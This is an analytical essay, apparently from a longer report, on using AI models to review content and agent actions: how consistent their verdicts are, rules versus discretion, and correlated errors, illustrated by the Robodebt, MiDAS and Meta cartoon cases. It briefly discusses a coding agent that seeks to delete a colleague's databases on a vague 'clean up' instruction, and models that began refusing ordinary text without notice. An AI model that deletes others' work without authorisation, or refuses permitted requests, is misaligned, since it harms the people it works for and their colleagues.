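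The first version cut the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), and later work by the developers of the SGLang server software reduced the loss to about 34%. A single request that needs determinism can also slow every other request in its batch, which reduced output by 56% in one test in *LLM-42* (2026). *LLM-42* suggests that the slowdown may explain why operators have mostly kept deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Its method checks only the requests that need a repeatable answer and redoes their work where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that their shape stays the same.

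Servers often save the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse, like batching, can change a model's output, even when the server handles one request at a time. Such reuse is likely with AI reviewers because many of their prompts begin with the same policy text.

A careful operator can make a particular model's verdicts repeatable on particular equipment. This does not make a borderline verdict less arbitrary. If "violation" is only slightly more probable than "no violation", the reviewer will return "violation" every time for that exact text, but one added comma may still reverse the verdict.

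### How often verdicts change on a second run

Most measurements of consistency come from a closely related task, in which one model grades the work of others against written criteria. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 reports from AI agents that had left part of a review unfinished. The model decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most splits were over whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

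*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found more variation in a smaller test. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about 32% of the time. The average disagreement across all 50 prompts, 6.4%, describes neither group well.

Borderline cases account for the instability in other tests too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran five passes with Jev, a fast model built to return a decision and a probability. On one set of graded answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a language model in the same study, was less consistent and repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 cases (86.6%). In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five decision models repeated all 50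 of their verdicts, and the fifth repeated 96%. Jev's probabilities were identical in only 36% of those repeats, but the changes were too small to alter any verdict.

Overall detection rates can hide this variation. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested content-moderation systems and found that OpenAI's moderation model caught 74.1% of harmful prompts, a rate that varied by about 0.1 percentage points over five runs. Two runs could both catch 74% of violations without catching the same ones, so some users would get a different result on another run even though the overall rate stayed the same.

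### What voting can and cannot do

An operator can reduce noise by running the same review several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose a borderline post gets the minority verdict 10% of the time. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them gives that verdict, which happens with probability

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If the operator takes a majority of three independent runs, the minority verdict wins only when it comes up at least twice:

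3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Two such votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.028 × 0.972, or about 5%.

| Chance of the minority verdict in one run | Two single runs disagree | Two majority votes of three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 20% | 32% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row roughly matches the ten unstable prompts in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Voting would help there, but it would triple the cost, and almost one in five pairs of votes would still disagree. Voting does not help with a post on which the model is evenly split.

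Voting also doesn't correct bias. If the model reaches the right verdict on a post in only 10% of runs, a majority vote over three runs will be right just 2.8% of the time, so voting makes the reviewer more consistent but less accurate on that post.

### When the wording changes

Rewording a question is a harder test of consistency than repeating it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in names, clause order or image layout. Some of these changes also alter the correct answer.

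The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

Scores will inevitably fall somewhat when one mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because models tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and would get the same question right four times running 97.5% of the time. Its score for the whole family of four questions was 92.4%. Almost all of the drop came from changing the question rather than repeating it.

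Failure on one version was also a poor predictor of failure on the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had a mistake on only one of the four questions. An operator who tests a reviewer on one phrasing of a case therefore learns less than it might seem about how it will handle another. A user whose advertisement is blocked can keep rewriting it until a version gets through.

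These results probably overstate how often wording would matter in routine review. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for whole families. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly but did not attempt the other versions, so the study does not show whether they would have done worse on those.

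More computation helped some models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent more effort on reasoning, its score for whole families rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, whereas Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. Lowering the temperature is less promising. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often two small models gave inconsistent preferences between the same pair of answers. The rate ranged from about 12% on easy pairs to 41% on hard ones, and was nearly the same at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

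### When different models apply the same policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to routine review. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, they gave several models a policy of about 3,000 words and asked them to label 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. The policy combined Bluesky's public guidelines with detailed rules that the researchers adapted largely from the documentation of Hive, a company whose software Bluesky uses.

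Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that discounts matches expected by chance and equals 1 when two reviewers always agree. When choosing between 11 labels, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 agreed substantially, scoring 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and higher on the rest. By contrast, earlier research summarised in *xList-Hate* (2026) found that models often disagree markedly about hate speech.

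The researchers also asked the models which of the policy's 177 rules supported each verdict. When Gemma and Qwen chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (rank correlation 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. Their disagreements seem to come at least partly from reading the policy differently, and running either model repeatedly would not resolve that difference.

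One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat because it promoted violence. Qwen allowed it as political opinion, citing a rule that protects vigorous debate. Another post said of the American government, "Kill it with fire!" Qwen labelled this a threat, while Gemma treated it as hyperbole and cited the rule protecting debate. Neither model was stricter on both posts, so adjusting a threshold would not have made them agree.

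Sometimes one model's label was plainly better. When Gemma called a post sexually suggestive and Qwen called it pornographic, human assessors preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. But across all the disagreements, when two assessors each chose the better verdict, their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement was 0.81 when people first labelled the posts. People given the time can evidently apply this policy fairly consistently, but they tend to disagree about the posts on which the models disagree.

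Agreement is also weak evidence of fidelity. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, more than half of the posts that Gemma or Qwen flagged were acceptable according to the human labels. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, caught 67% of violations, and 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable. Bluesky's own system had no false positives in that sample but caught only 12% of violations. The sample contained 27 violating posts, so these percentages are rough.

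When the researchers varied how much of the policy they supplied, Gemma and Qwen made the same flag-or-allow decision on 95% to 96% of the random posts. This figure also needs careful reading, because only 2.7% of those posts broke the policy, so the posts whose decisions changed outnumbered the violations. Some of those changes were improvements, since a fuller policy gave the models information they had lacked.

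A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. GPT-4.1 refused far more text about Israel in August 2025 than before, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Refusing to repeat a text is different from enforcing a platform's policy, but an unannounced change to a model could affect both.

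Operators can guard against model changes by naming an exact version instead of "latest", or by running a downloadable model on their own machines. With a hosted model, this works only while the vendor keeps that version available. When *BELLS-O* repeated its tests, xAI had already withdrawn one of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Treating like cases alike

Researchers usually test whether a reviewer treats like cases alike by changing one detail that should not matter. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added markers of a speaker's ethnicity to posts and asked four language models whether the posts were hate speech. Some verdicts flipped, and the flip rate depended on the model, the ethnicity, and whether the text stated the ethnicity or only implied it, for instance through dialect. Those models are now old, so their flip rates may not apply to current ones. Running them deterministically would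 not have solved the problem, because a model can make the same unfair distinction every time.

Legal experiments give a more favourable picture. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o the materials from an experiment with human judges and found that the model applied precedent more strictly than they did. Legally irrelevant facts about the people involved mostly did not affect its decisions. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), varied whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. GPT reached the legally correct outcome in every case, compared with 52% for the judges. Sympathy did not sway the judges either, so their departures from the law had some other cause. Such departures may not always be mistakes.

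These experiments work because their designers knew which facts were irrelevant, but moderation policies often don't specify this. Under the policy in the Bluesky study, reviewers are supposed to consider cultural context and intent when they decide whether a post is hateful. A slur may be an attack from one speaker and a joke among friends from another, so a reviewer that changes its verdict when it learns who is speaking may be showing prejudice or following the policy.

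An operator can test thousands of paired cases and retrain a model that fails, but only for differences between cases that someone has thought to test. The people responsible for the policy have to decide whether each difference should affect the reviewer's decision. Until they do, better consistency results from a vendor may show only that the reviewer gives the same decision when it sees the same case again.

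## When applying a rule uniformly gives the wrong answer

Premise 3 is that good enforcement means applying the policy's text uniformly. Premises 1 and 2 describe how a machine behaves, so tests can support or undermine them, but premise 3 is about what enforcement is for. If premise 3 is true, a reviewer that gives every case the verdict the text requires has done its whole job.

Applying rules uniformly is valuable, above all because it protects against officials who favour some people over others. But premise 3 is too strong. The text of a policy often leaves open which cases it covers, and even when the text is clear, following it sometimes defeats the policy's purpose.

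### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast. If the law only requires a reasonable speed, it is a standard, and a police officer or a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, bases the distinction on when this decision is made, regardless of how detailed the law is. A speed limit that varied with the weather and the type of vehicle would therefore still be a rule, however complicated.

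Rules usually cost more to create, according to Kaplow, while standards cost more to apply. Adjudicators have to work out what a standard requires in each case, and so do people deciding how to act. High volume therefore favours rules. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* every time someone applies it, it becomes the cheaper choice once the number of cases *n* is large enough that

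*n* × *s* > *F*.

A rule that takes an extra $50,000 of work but saves 50 cents a case pays for itself after 100,000 cases. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

Rules fit some cases badly. Suppose a platform bans links in first messages to stop scams. The ban is overinclusive, because it blocks a volunteer from sending a newcomer a safety guide that the newcomer requested in a public post. It is also underinclusive, because it misses a scammer who spells out a web address in words.

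A language model can apply a standard such as "no hostile messages" to a million posts at about the same cost as a long list of forbidden insults, which makes standards more practical at high volume. Users benefit less, since they still cannot look up what the model will count as "hostile".

### The settled core and the unsettled edge

Even a clear rule leaves some cases undecided. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He distinguished a word's "core of settled meaning" from a "penumbra of debatable cases" (passage reproduced in Harvard's *legal theory* materials). A more detailed rule settles some of these cases but leaves others open. If the park authority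 adds bicycles to the list, for example, it still has to decide whether electric scooters are covered.

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but a memorial seems to have little to do with the reasons for the ban. According to a discussion of the debate in Jotwell, the literal wording could also exclude baby strollers, but the rule's purpose resolves the difficulty before anyone notices it.

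*Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (Tamanaha, 2008) sums up the disagreement between Hart, who held that rules have a core literal meaning that readers can identify without considering purpose, and Fuller, who held that purpose always plays a part, often implicitly. Tamanaha saw a strong consensus on Hart's side. Hart also had a good reply to critics who made too much of the unclear cases. As Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) explains in its notes on his article, most laws apply quite clearly most of the time, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow.

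Enforcing the rule does not require settling whether purpose is part of what "vehicle" means or a separate reason for making an exception. Either way, someone has to notice that the truck on the pedestal differs from a truck driving across the grass.

### Facts, words and purpose

Judgement in enforcement involves three tasks that are easily confused. Suppose a park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe, and a park keeper sees a van behind a hedge. The keeper has to find the relevant facts, such as whether the van is inside the park boundary. The keeper also has to decide whether the van counts as a vehicle, since it may have no engine and serve as a coffee stall. Finally, the keeper may have to recognise that enforcing the ban would defeat its purpose, as it would if the van were an ambulance coming to help a visitor who had collapsed.

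Each task needs a different remedy when it goes wrong. More information can fill a gap in the facts, and a definition or an example can clarify the words. When a rule defeats its own purpose, someone needs discretion, which is permission to depart from the rule or fill it in. The keeper may have the judgement to see that the ambulance should come in but lack the discretion to open the gate.

Premise 3 is compatible with fact-finding, because nobody can apply a text without knowing what happened. It offers little help when a rule's wording is unclear, since an enforcer could apply either of two readings uniformly. In the ambulance case it gives the wrong answer, which is to keep the gate shut and amend the rule later, when the amendment can help only future patients.

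### Individual justice and the danger of discretion

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Algorithms generalise, so a system that assesses loan applications from income, age and postcode must treat two applicants with the same entries alike, even if one has just paid off a dead parent's debts. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

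This conclusion is easier to accept for a system with a fixed set of fields than for a language model, which could read the applicant's letter about the debts. People generalise too, and an experienced loan officer has probably formed views about such letters. But a person with the right authority can accept a reason that the policy doesn't list and then answer for that decision. A model may identify the same reason, but it has no such authority unless the operator grants it, and a person or an organisation must still answer for the result.

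Discretion also allows favouritism and prejudice. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials who awarded student grants could once treat students in the same situation differently. An official could give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

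Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver might give a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. Cameras and computers later took over most of this work, and the driver's manner no longer mattered. But the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity and argue that ignoring the circumstances of a case can itself be arbitrary.

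The same discretion let one official penalise a girl for sewing and another excuse a driver who had seen no sign. Dutch law had ways to restrain that kind of penalty without forbidding that kind of leniency. Officials had to justify decisions, superiors had to sign some of them, and citizens could appeal to a court. Premise 3 leaves out these safeguards and makes the abuse of discretion a reason to eliminate discretion altogether.

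### Where discretion goes

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials not only carry out policy but also make it, in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis). Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so officials' decisions determine what a policy means for each person. A welfare worker, for example, has to decide whether an applicant is employable, and another official has to decide whether a student's parents are unwilling to pay or short of money.

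Bovens and Zouridis trace how this power moved in the Dutch grants office. In the mid-1960s, computers began storing records and printing decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed each decision, and the official accepted or rejected it. After a 1986 law, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. In the late 1990s, students increasingly entered the data themselves.

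The law's vague terms still needed interpreting, and system designers now did this. They chose the definitions and turned open-ended provisions into decision trees that applied to everyone. An administrative court rejected their translation of the travel expense rules into software. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want parliament to check such translations and citizens to have access to the decision trees. They also favour hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust.

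The same shift happens with AI reviewers, but publication helps less. A lawyer can read a decision tree and find the branch that treats a student unfairly. If an operator publishes the policy in a language model's prompt, users still won't know whether the model will classify a sarcastic reply as "hostile", because that depends partly on training by another company. Some of the discretion that front-line staff once had goes to whoever writes the prompt, and some goes to the model's developer, who may never have considered the question.

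### The case against relying on a prompt

Neumann and Turk argue in their July 2026 critique that a policy written into a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. One reason is that models receive several layers of instructions, and the developer's instructions can override a rule that the operator intends to be firm.

Neumann and Turk argue that moderation involves more than applying a written policy. Moderators discuss borderline cases, users appeal, and communities change their minds about what words mean. When a language model applies the policy, the people who write the policy may reword it to suit the model. Volunteer moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, which leaves members subject to instructions they cannot read. They conclude that AI systems should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, partly because a model cannot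 take responsibility for its verdicts.

The paper is a short argument with no experiment, and its claims about reliability rest on earlier research. A community could avoid some of the harms it describes by publishing its prompt and keeping a human appeals process. The claim that AI "can only look backward", because models learn from past language, is harder to assess. An operator can already put a new definition in the prompt, so the claim depends on how well models use it.

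### A slur used by the group it targets

Some people reclaim slurs that target their own group, using them to express pride or affection. A uniform ban on these words silences people it was meant to protect. A reviewer needs to know who is speaking, to whom, and with what intent. The speaker's identity alone is not enough, because members of a group can also use the slur to demean each other.

A reviewer will often lack some of this information. The prompt that Meta's researchers describe includes the account's biography and recent posts, which may reveal whether the author belongs to the group. But many users do not disclose their ethnicity or sexuality, and demanding proof would create a serious privacy problem. Even a detailed profile may not show whether two people are friends.

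In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well models distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses of slurs. Their November 2026 audit used 300 English posts, 100 each for a racist, a homophobic and a misogynistic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four AI moderation products. They used Perspective API, an older moderation tool, as a baseline.

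The systems agreed poorly with the majority of annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. On the racist slur, nearly all of them scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the researchers gave them fuller instructions. Yet Llama 3 and two other models were highly consistent, giving essentially identical explanations all three times the researchers asked each question.

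Moderation models sometimes gave the wrong answer even when the policy's wording supported the right one. The policy for LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang point out that reclaimed uses of slurs should not count under that definition, yet the model often flagged them. Google's ShieldGemma had a less helpful policy, which explicitly prohibited racial slurs but allowed positive references to a protected group, so a proud use of a slur fell under both rules.

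The fuller instructions defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Four of the six systems that could take such additions improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Chance and Chang measured the change with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of posts labelled "reclaimed" that really were, with recall *R*, the share of reclaimed posts that the system found:

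F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the roughly 0.74 that a system would get by always answering "reclaimed" (precision 0.59, recall 1). Much of the gain came from treating all posts more leniently. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the prompt appeared in explanations of both verdicts. For instance, "reclamatory" became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the racist slur was derogatory. An operator who saw the policy's vocabulary in an explanation could easily conclude that the model had applied the policy correctly.

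The audit has limits. The annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this. The fuller prompt did, and it also gave a clearer definition, so its effect can't be attributed to either change alone. Some low scores may also reflect a mismatch of tasks. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, was a tool for checking requests to chatbots. The annotators also sometimes disagreed.

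The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the versions of Llama and Gemma were small even then. Newer models may do much better, although Meta staff have reported that the company's AI reviewers handle nuance poorly.

Chance and Chang suggest sending categories that depend on context to human review. That will help only if the reviewer knows the context. A contractor on another continent who sees the same isolated post may know no more than the model. The audit's annotators could judge the posts because they belonged to the communities concerned, and few moderation queues are guaranteed to have such reviewers.

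### A threat quoted in order to report it

Suppose a user posts, "My ex sent me this last night: 'I know where you live and I'm coming over.' What should I do?" A reviewer that applied a rule against posting threats literally would remove this request for help because it quotes a threat. To judge the post correctly, the reviewer has to consider who made the threat and why the user is repeating it.

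An AI reviewer that receives the whole post, including the sentence before the threat and the question after it, has the context it needs to recognise that the threat is a quotation. In 2024 research that Chance and Chang cite, Gligorić and colleagues found that systems that confuse using words with mentioning them censor people who speak out against abuse. Teaching the systems this distinction helped. The operator can also write an exception for quotations into the policy.

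The case becomes harder when the context is outside the post. The user may post only a screenshot of the message and explain it in a later reply, which the reviewer may never receive. Abusers could also imitate posts that qualify for an exception. Someone could put a threat in quotation marks, attribute it to "a friend" and send it to the intended victim. The words might be identical to those in an honest report, so the reviewer would need to know the relationship between the two accounts to tell them apart.

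### An instruction to "clean up"

In the third case, a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the test databases", and the agent finds five. The agent created three that morning, and the developer's colleague created the other two. The agent asks to delete all five. The company's policy forbids destructive actions that the user hasn't authorised, so the verdict depends on whether "clean up" authorised deleting all five.

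The answer to that question depends partly on who made each database, whether anyone still uses it and whether a backup exists. Codex's reviewer can see the results of earlier commands, which might show that two of the databases belong to a colleague. Claude Code's reviewer can't see those results, so it might miss this. Neither reviewer would have a record of the developer and the colleague agreeing over lunch to delete everything.

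No definition of "destructive" would resolve this, because the ambiguity is in the user's words. A reviewer that always treated "clean up" as permission would let the agent delete the colleague's work, while one that always required the word "delete" would stop the agent from removing temporary files it had just made. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own tests also came from misjudging authorisation.

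This case is easier to resolve than the slur case because the developer, who knows the answer, is usually available. Asking takes a minute, while a wrong deletion may be permanent, so the reviewer could let the agent delete its own three databases and have it ask about the other two.

### Moderators who had no discretion

Defenders of AI review can object that this section compares machines with an idealised human reviewer. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), who present a small language model for moderation in *CoPE*, write that front-line moderators are "largely not *allowed* to use discretion". Platforms give them black-and-white rules that leave as little as possible to personal judgement, so that hundreds or thousands of people reach the same verdicts. Policy and escalation teams can consider a platform's wider priorities, but they are too slow to examine more than a tiny fraction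 of cases. This description is plausible, although two of the researchers work at Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, and so have a commercial interest in the comparison.

If human moderators already have to apply rules mechanically, replacing them with AI removes less judgement than critics suppose. A contractor who must delete every listed slur will delete a reclaimed one too. Kath and colleagues note that language models can reason about the intent behind a post, so they may even restore some judgement. CoPE's developers report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of much larger models across seven kinds of harmful content. However, they trained it on deliberately unambiguous examples, so this result is better evidence of its accuracy on clear cases than on borderline ones.

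The objection holds for large platforms, which were not deciding each case on its individual merits before AI arrived, but it applies less well elsewhere. A developer approving an agent's command has full discretion over their own project, and the law often gives welfare officials some discretion. Even moderators working under a strict code have to establish facts and interpret words. The code may also include rules for escalation, so a contractor who has no authority to allow a reclaimed slur may be able to refer the case to someone who does.

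More importantly, the objection does not support premise 3. Platforms wrote rigid codes largely because they had to coordinate so many people. A single model needs less coordination, so an operator could give it a standard, the purpose of each rule and some room for exceptions. Anyone who praises language models for weighing intent and context already accepts that good enforcement requires more than matching cases to the text of a rule.

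Two problems would remain even with a much better model. The model cannot consider facts it never receives, such as a friendship between two users or an agreement made over lunch. And when a rule's wording clearly requires a bad result, someone must have the authority to set the rule aside, including in cases nobody foresaw.

A hardship clause can provide that authority, but appeals are a poor way to find the cases that need it. In the Dutch traffic system, a person looked at a fine only if the driver appealed, and few did. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself create inequities. If exceptions go only to people who know how to complain, others with equally good reasons will still be held to the rule.

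## How one mistake spreads across every decision

Premise 4 is that an AI reviewer's mistakes are no worse than those of the people it replaces. The usual evidence is an average error rate, which doesn't show whether the mistakes are independent or share a cause. When a thousand moderators each misjudge a few posts a day for reasons of their own, their mistakes are spread across many kinds of post and user. A single AI reviewer that misreads a clause of the policy can make the same mistake on every post the clause covers.

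Correlated errors are mistakes that happen together because the decisions share a model, a prompt or a policy text. Consistency makes them more likely, since a reviewer that treats similar cases the same way will repeat its mistakes across them. An AI reviewer can therefore do more damage than the human reviewers it replaced, even if its error rate is lower.

### How correlation changes the number of errors

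Suppose that each of *n* decisions is wrong with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If *r* is 0, knowing that one decision is wrong doesn't change the probability that any other is wrong. If *r* is 1, either all the decisions are wrong or none are. The expected number of errors is *np* in both cases.

The variance of that number is the sum of each decision's own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of each pair, *rp*(1 − *p*). There are *n* decisions and *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, counting each pair in both orders, so

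variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 5%, the expected number of errors is 500. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, and the total will almost always fall between 435 and 565. If *r*, the correlation between errors in any two decisions, is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 219.

Even a correlation of 0.01 can describe a serious problem. A reviewer that handles 10,000 cases a day might have an error rate of 4.5% on 19 days out of 20, and 14.5% on the other day because of a faulty update. It would make 450 errors on a normal day and 1,450 on a bad one, which averages 500 and gives a correlation of exactly 0.01. An operator who tested it on a normal day would conclude that it was better than a human team with a steady error rate of 5%.

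Independent errors average out, so the error rate becomes more predictable as cases accumulate. But when errors are correlated, with *r* at 0.01, the standard deviation of the error rate never falls below about 2.2 percentage points, however many cases the reviewer handles.

Human moderators also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, because they share guidelines, training and managers. But people who disagree as much as the American asylum judges did cannot all be making the same mistake. Their inconsistency is unfair to the individuals it affects, but it limits how far one reviewer's misunderstanding can spread.

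In the Bluesky study, Gemma and Qwen interpreted parts of the same policy differently, so a platform that used only one of them would apply that model's misreadings to every post. An update can also introduce an error for everyone at once, as when Anthropic revised Claude Code's auto mode and everyone who received the update got its few new blind spots. Other errors start with a wrong entry in a reference list, and a person can face the same error at several institutions that use the same model. If the model that made a decision also reviews the appeal, it may repeat its mistake.

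### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a set of digital fingerprints that software uses to find copies of images and act on them automatically. This bank was for content linked to criminal organisations, and the cartoon was in it by mistake, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation.

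The original mistake was human. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter a bank of this kind. That safeguard makes a wrong entry less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage from one that gets through. In this case, the software then removed identical images across the platform.

Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and the people who reviewed the appeals cleared the cartoon in 210 cases, or about 98%. This suggests that most copies would have stayed up if a different person had judged each one. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

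Each successful appeal restored one post and left the bank unchanged. The pattern of removals and appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later when the Board raised the case. The user in that case had lost an appeal because Meta decided the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. It then reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them.

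### Robodebt in Australia

Two government benefit systems made mistakes of this kind on a much larger scale. Both applied fixed formulas and rules that people had chosen, and neither used a language model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not show it was wrong, the government demanded repayment.

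By law, however, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The annual total is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The formula therefore adds $1,000 the person never earned to every fortnight on benefits. Many people claim benefits because their income is uneven, so the formula was least reliable for the people it was used on.

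A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, investigated Robodebt, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for more detail. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

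Many people had objected. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer, began raising concerns with her supervisor in early 2016. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister that December.

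The tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected many of the debts. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, it was not satisfied in 431 cases that the debts were accurate, because they were based on averaging, but it accepted averaging in the circumstances in another 114 decisions. The Royal Commission found that the department corrected the individual cases as directed but otherwise ignored the rulings.

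Outside oversight failed partly because officials gave false information. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared for Cabinet.

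### MiDAS in Michigan

The US state of Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It relied on logic trees, in which each answer leads to a fixed next step. For example, the software made a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling.

The state later reviewed the findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, when it stopped letting the computer decide. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

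| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The findings and the cases already settled on appeal affected 49,910 people in total. The better-known 93% figure, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

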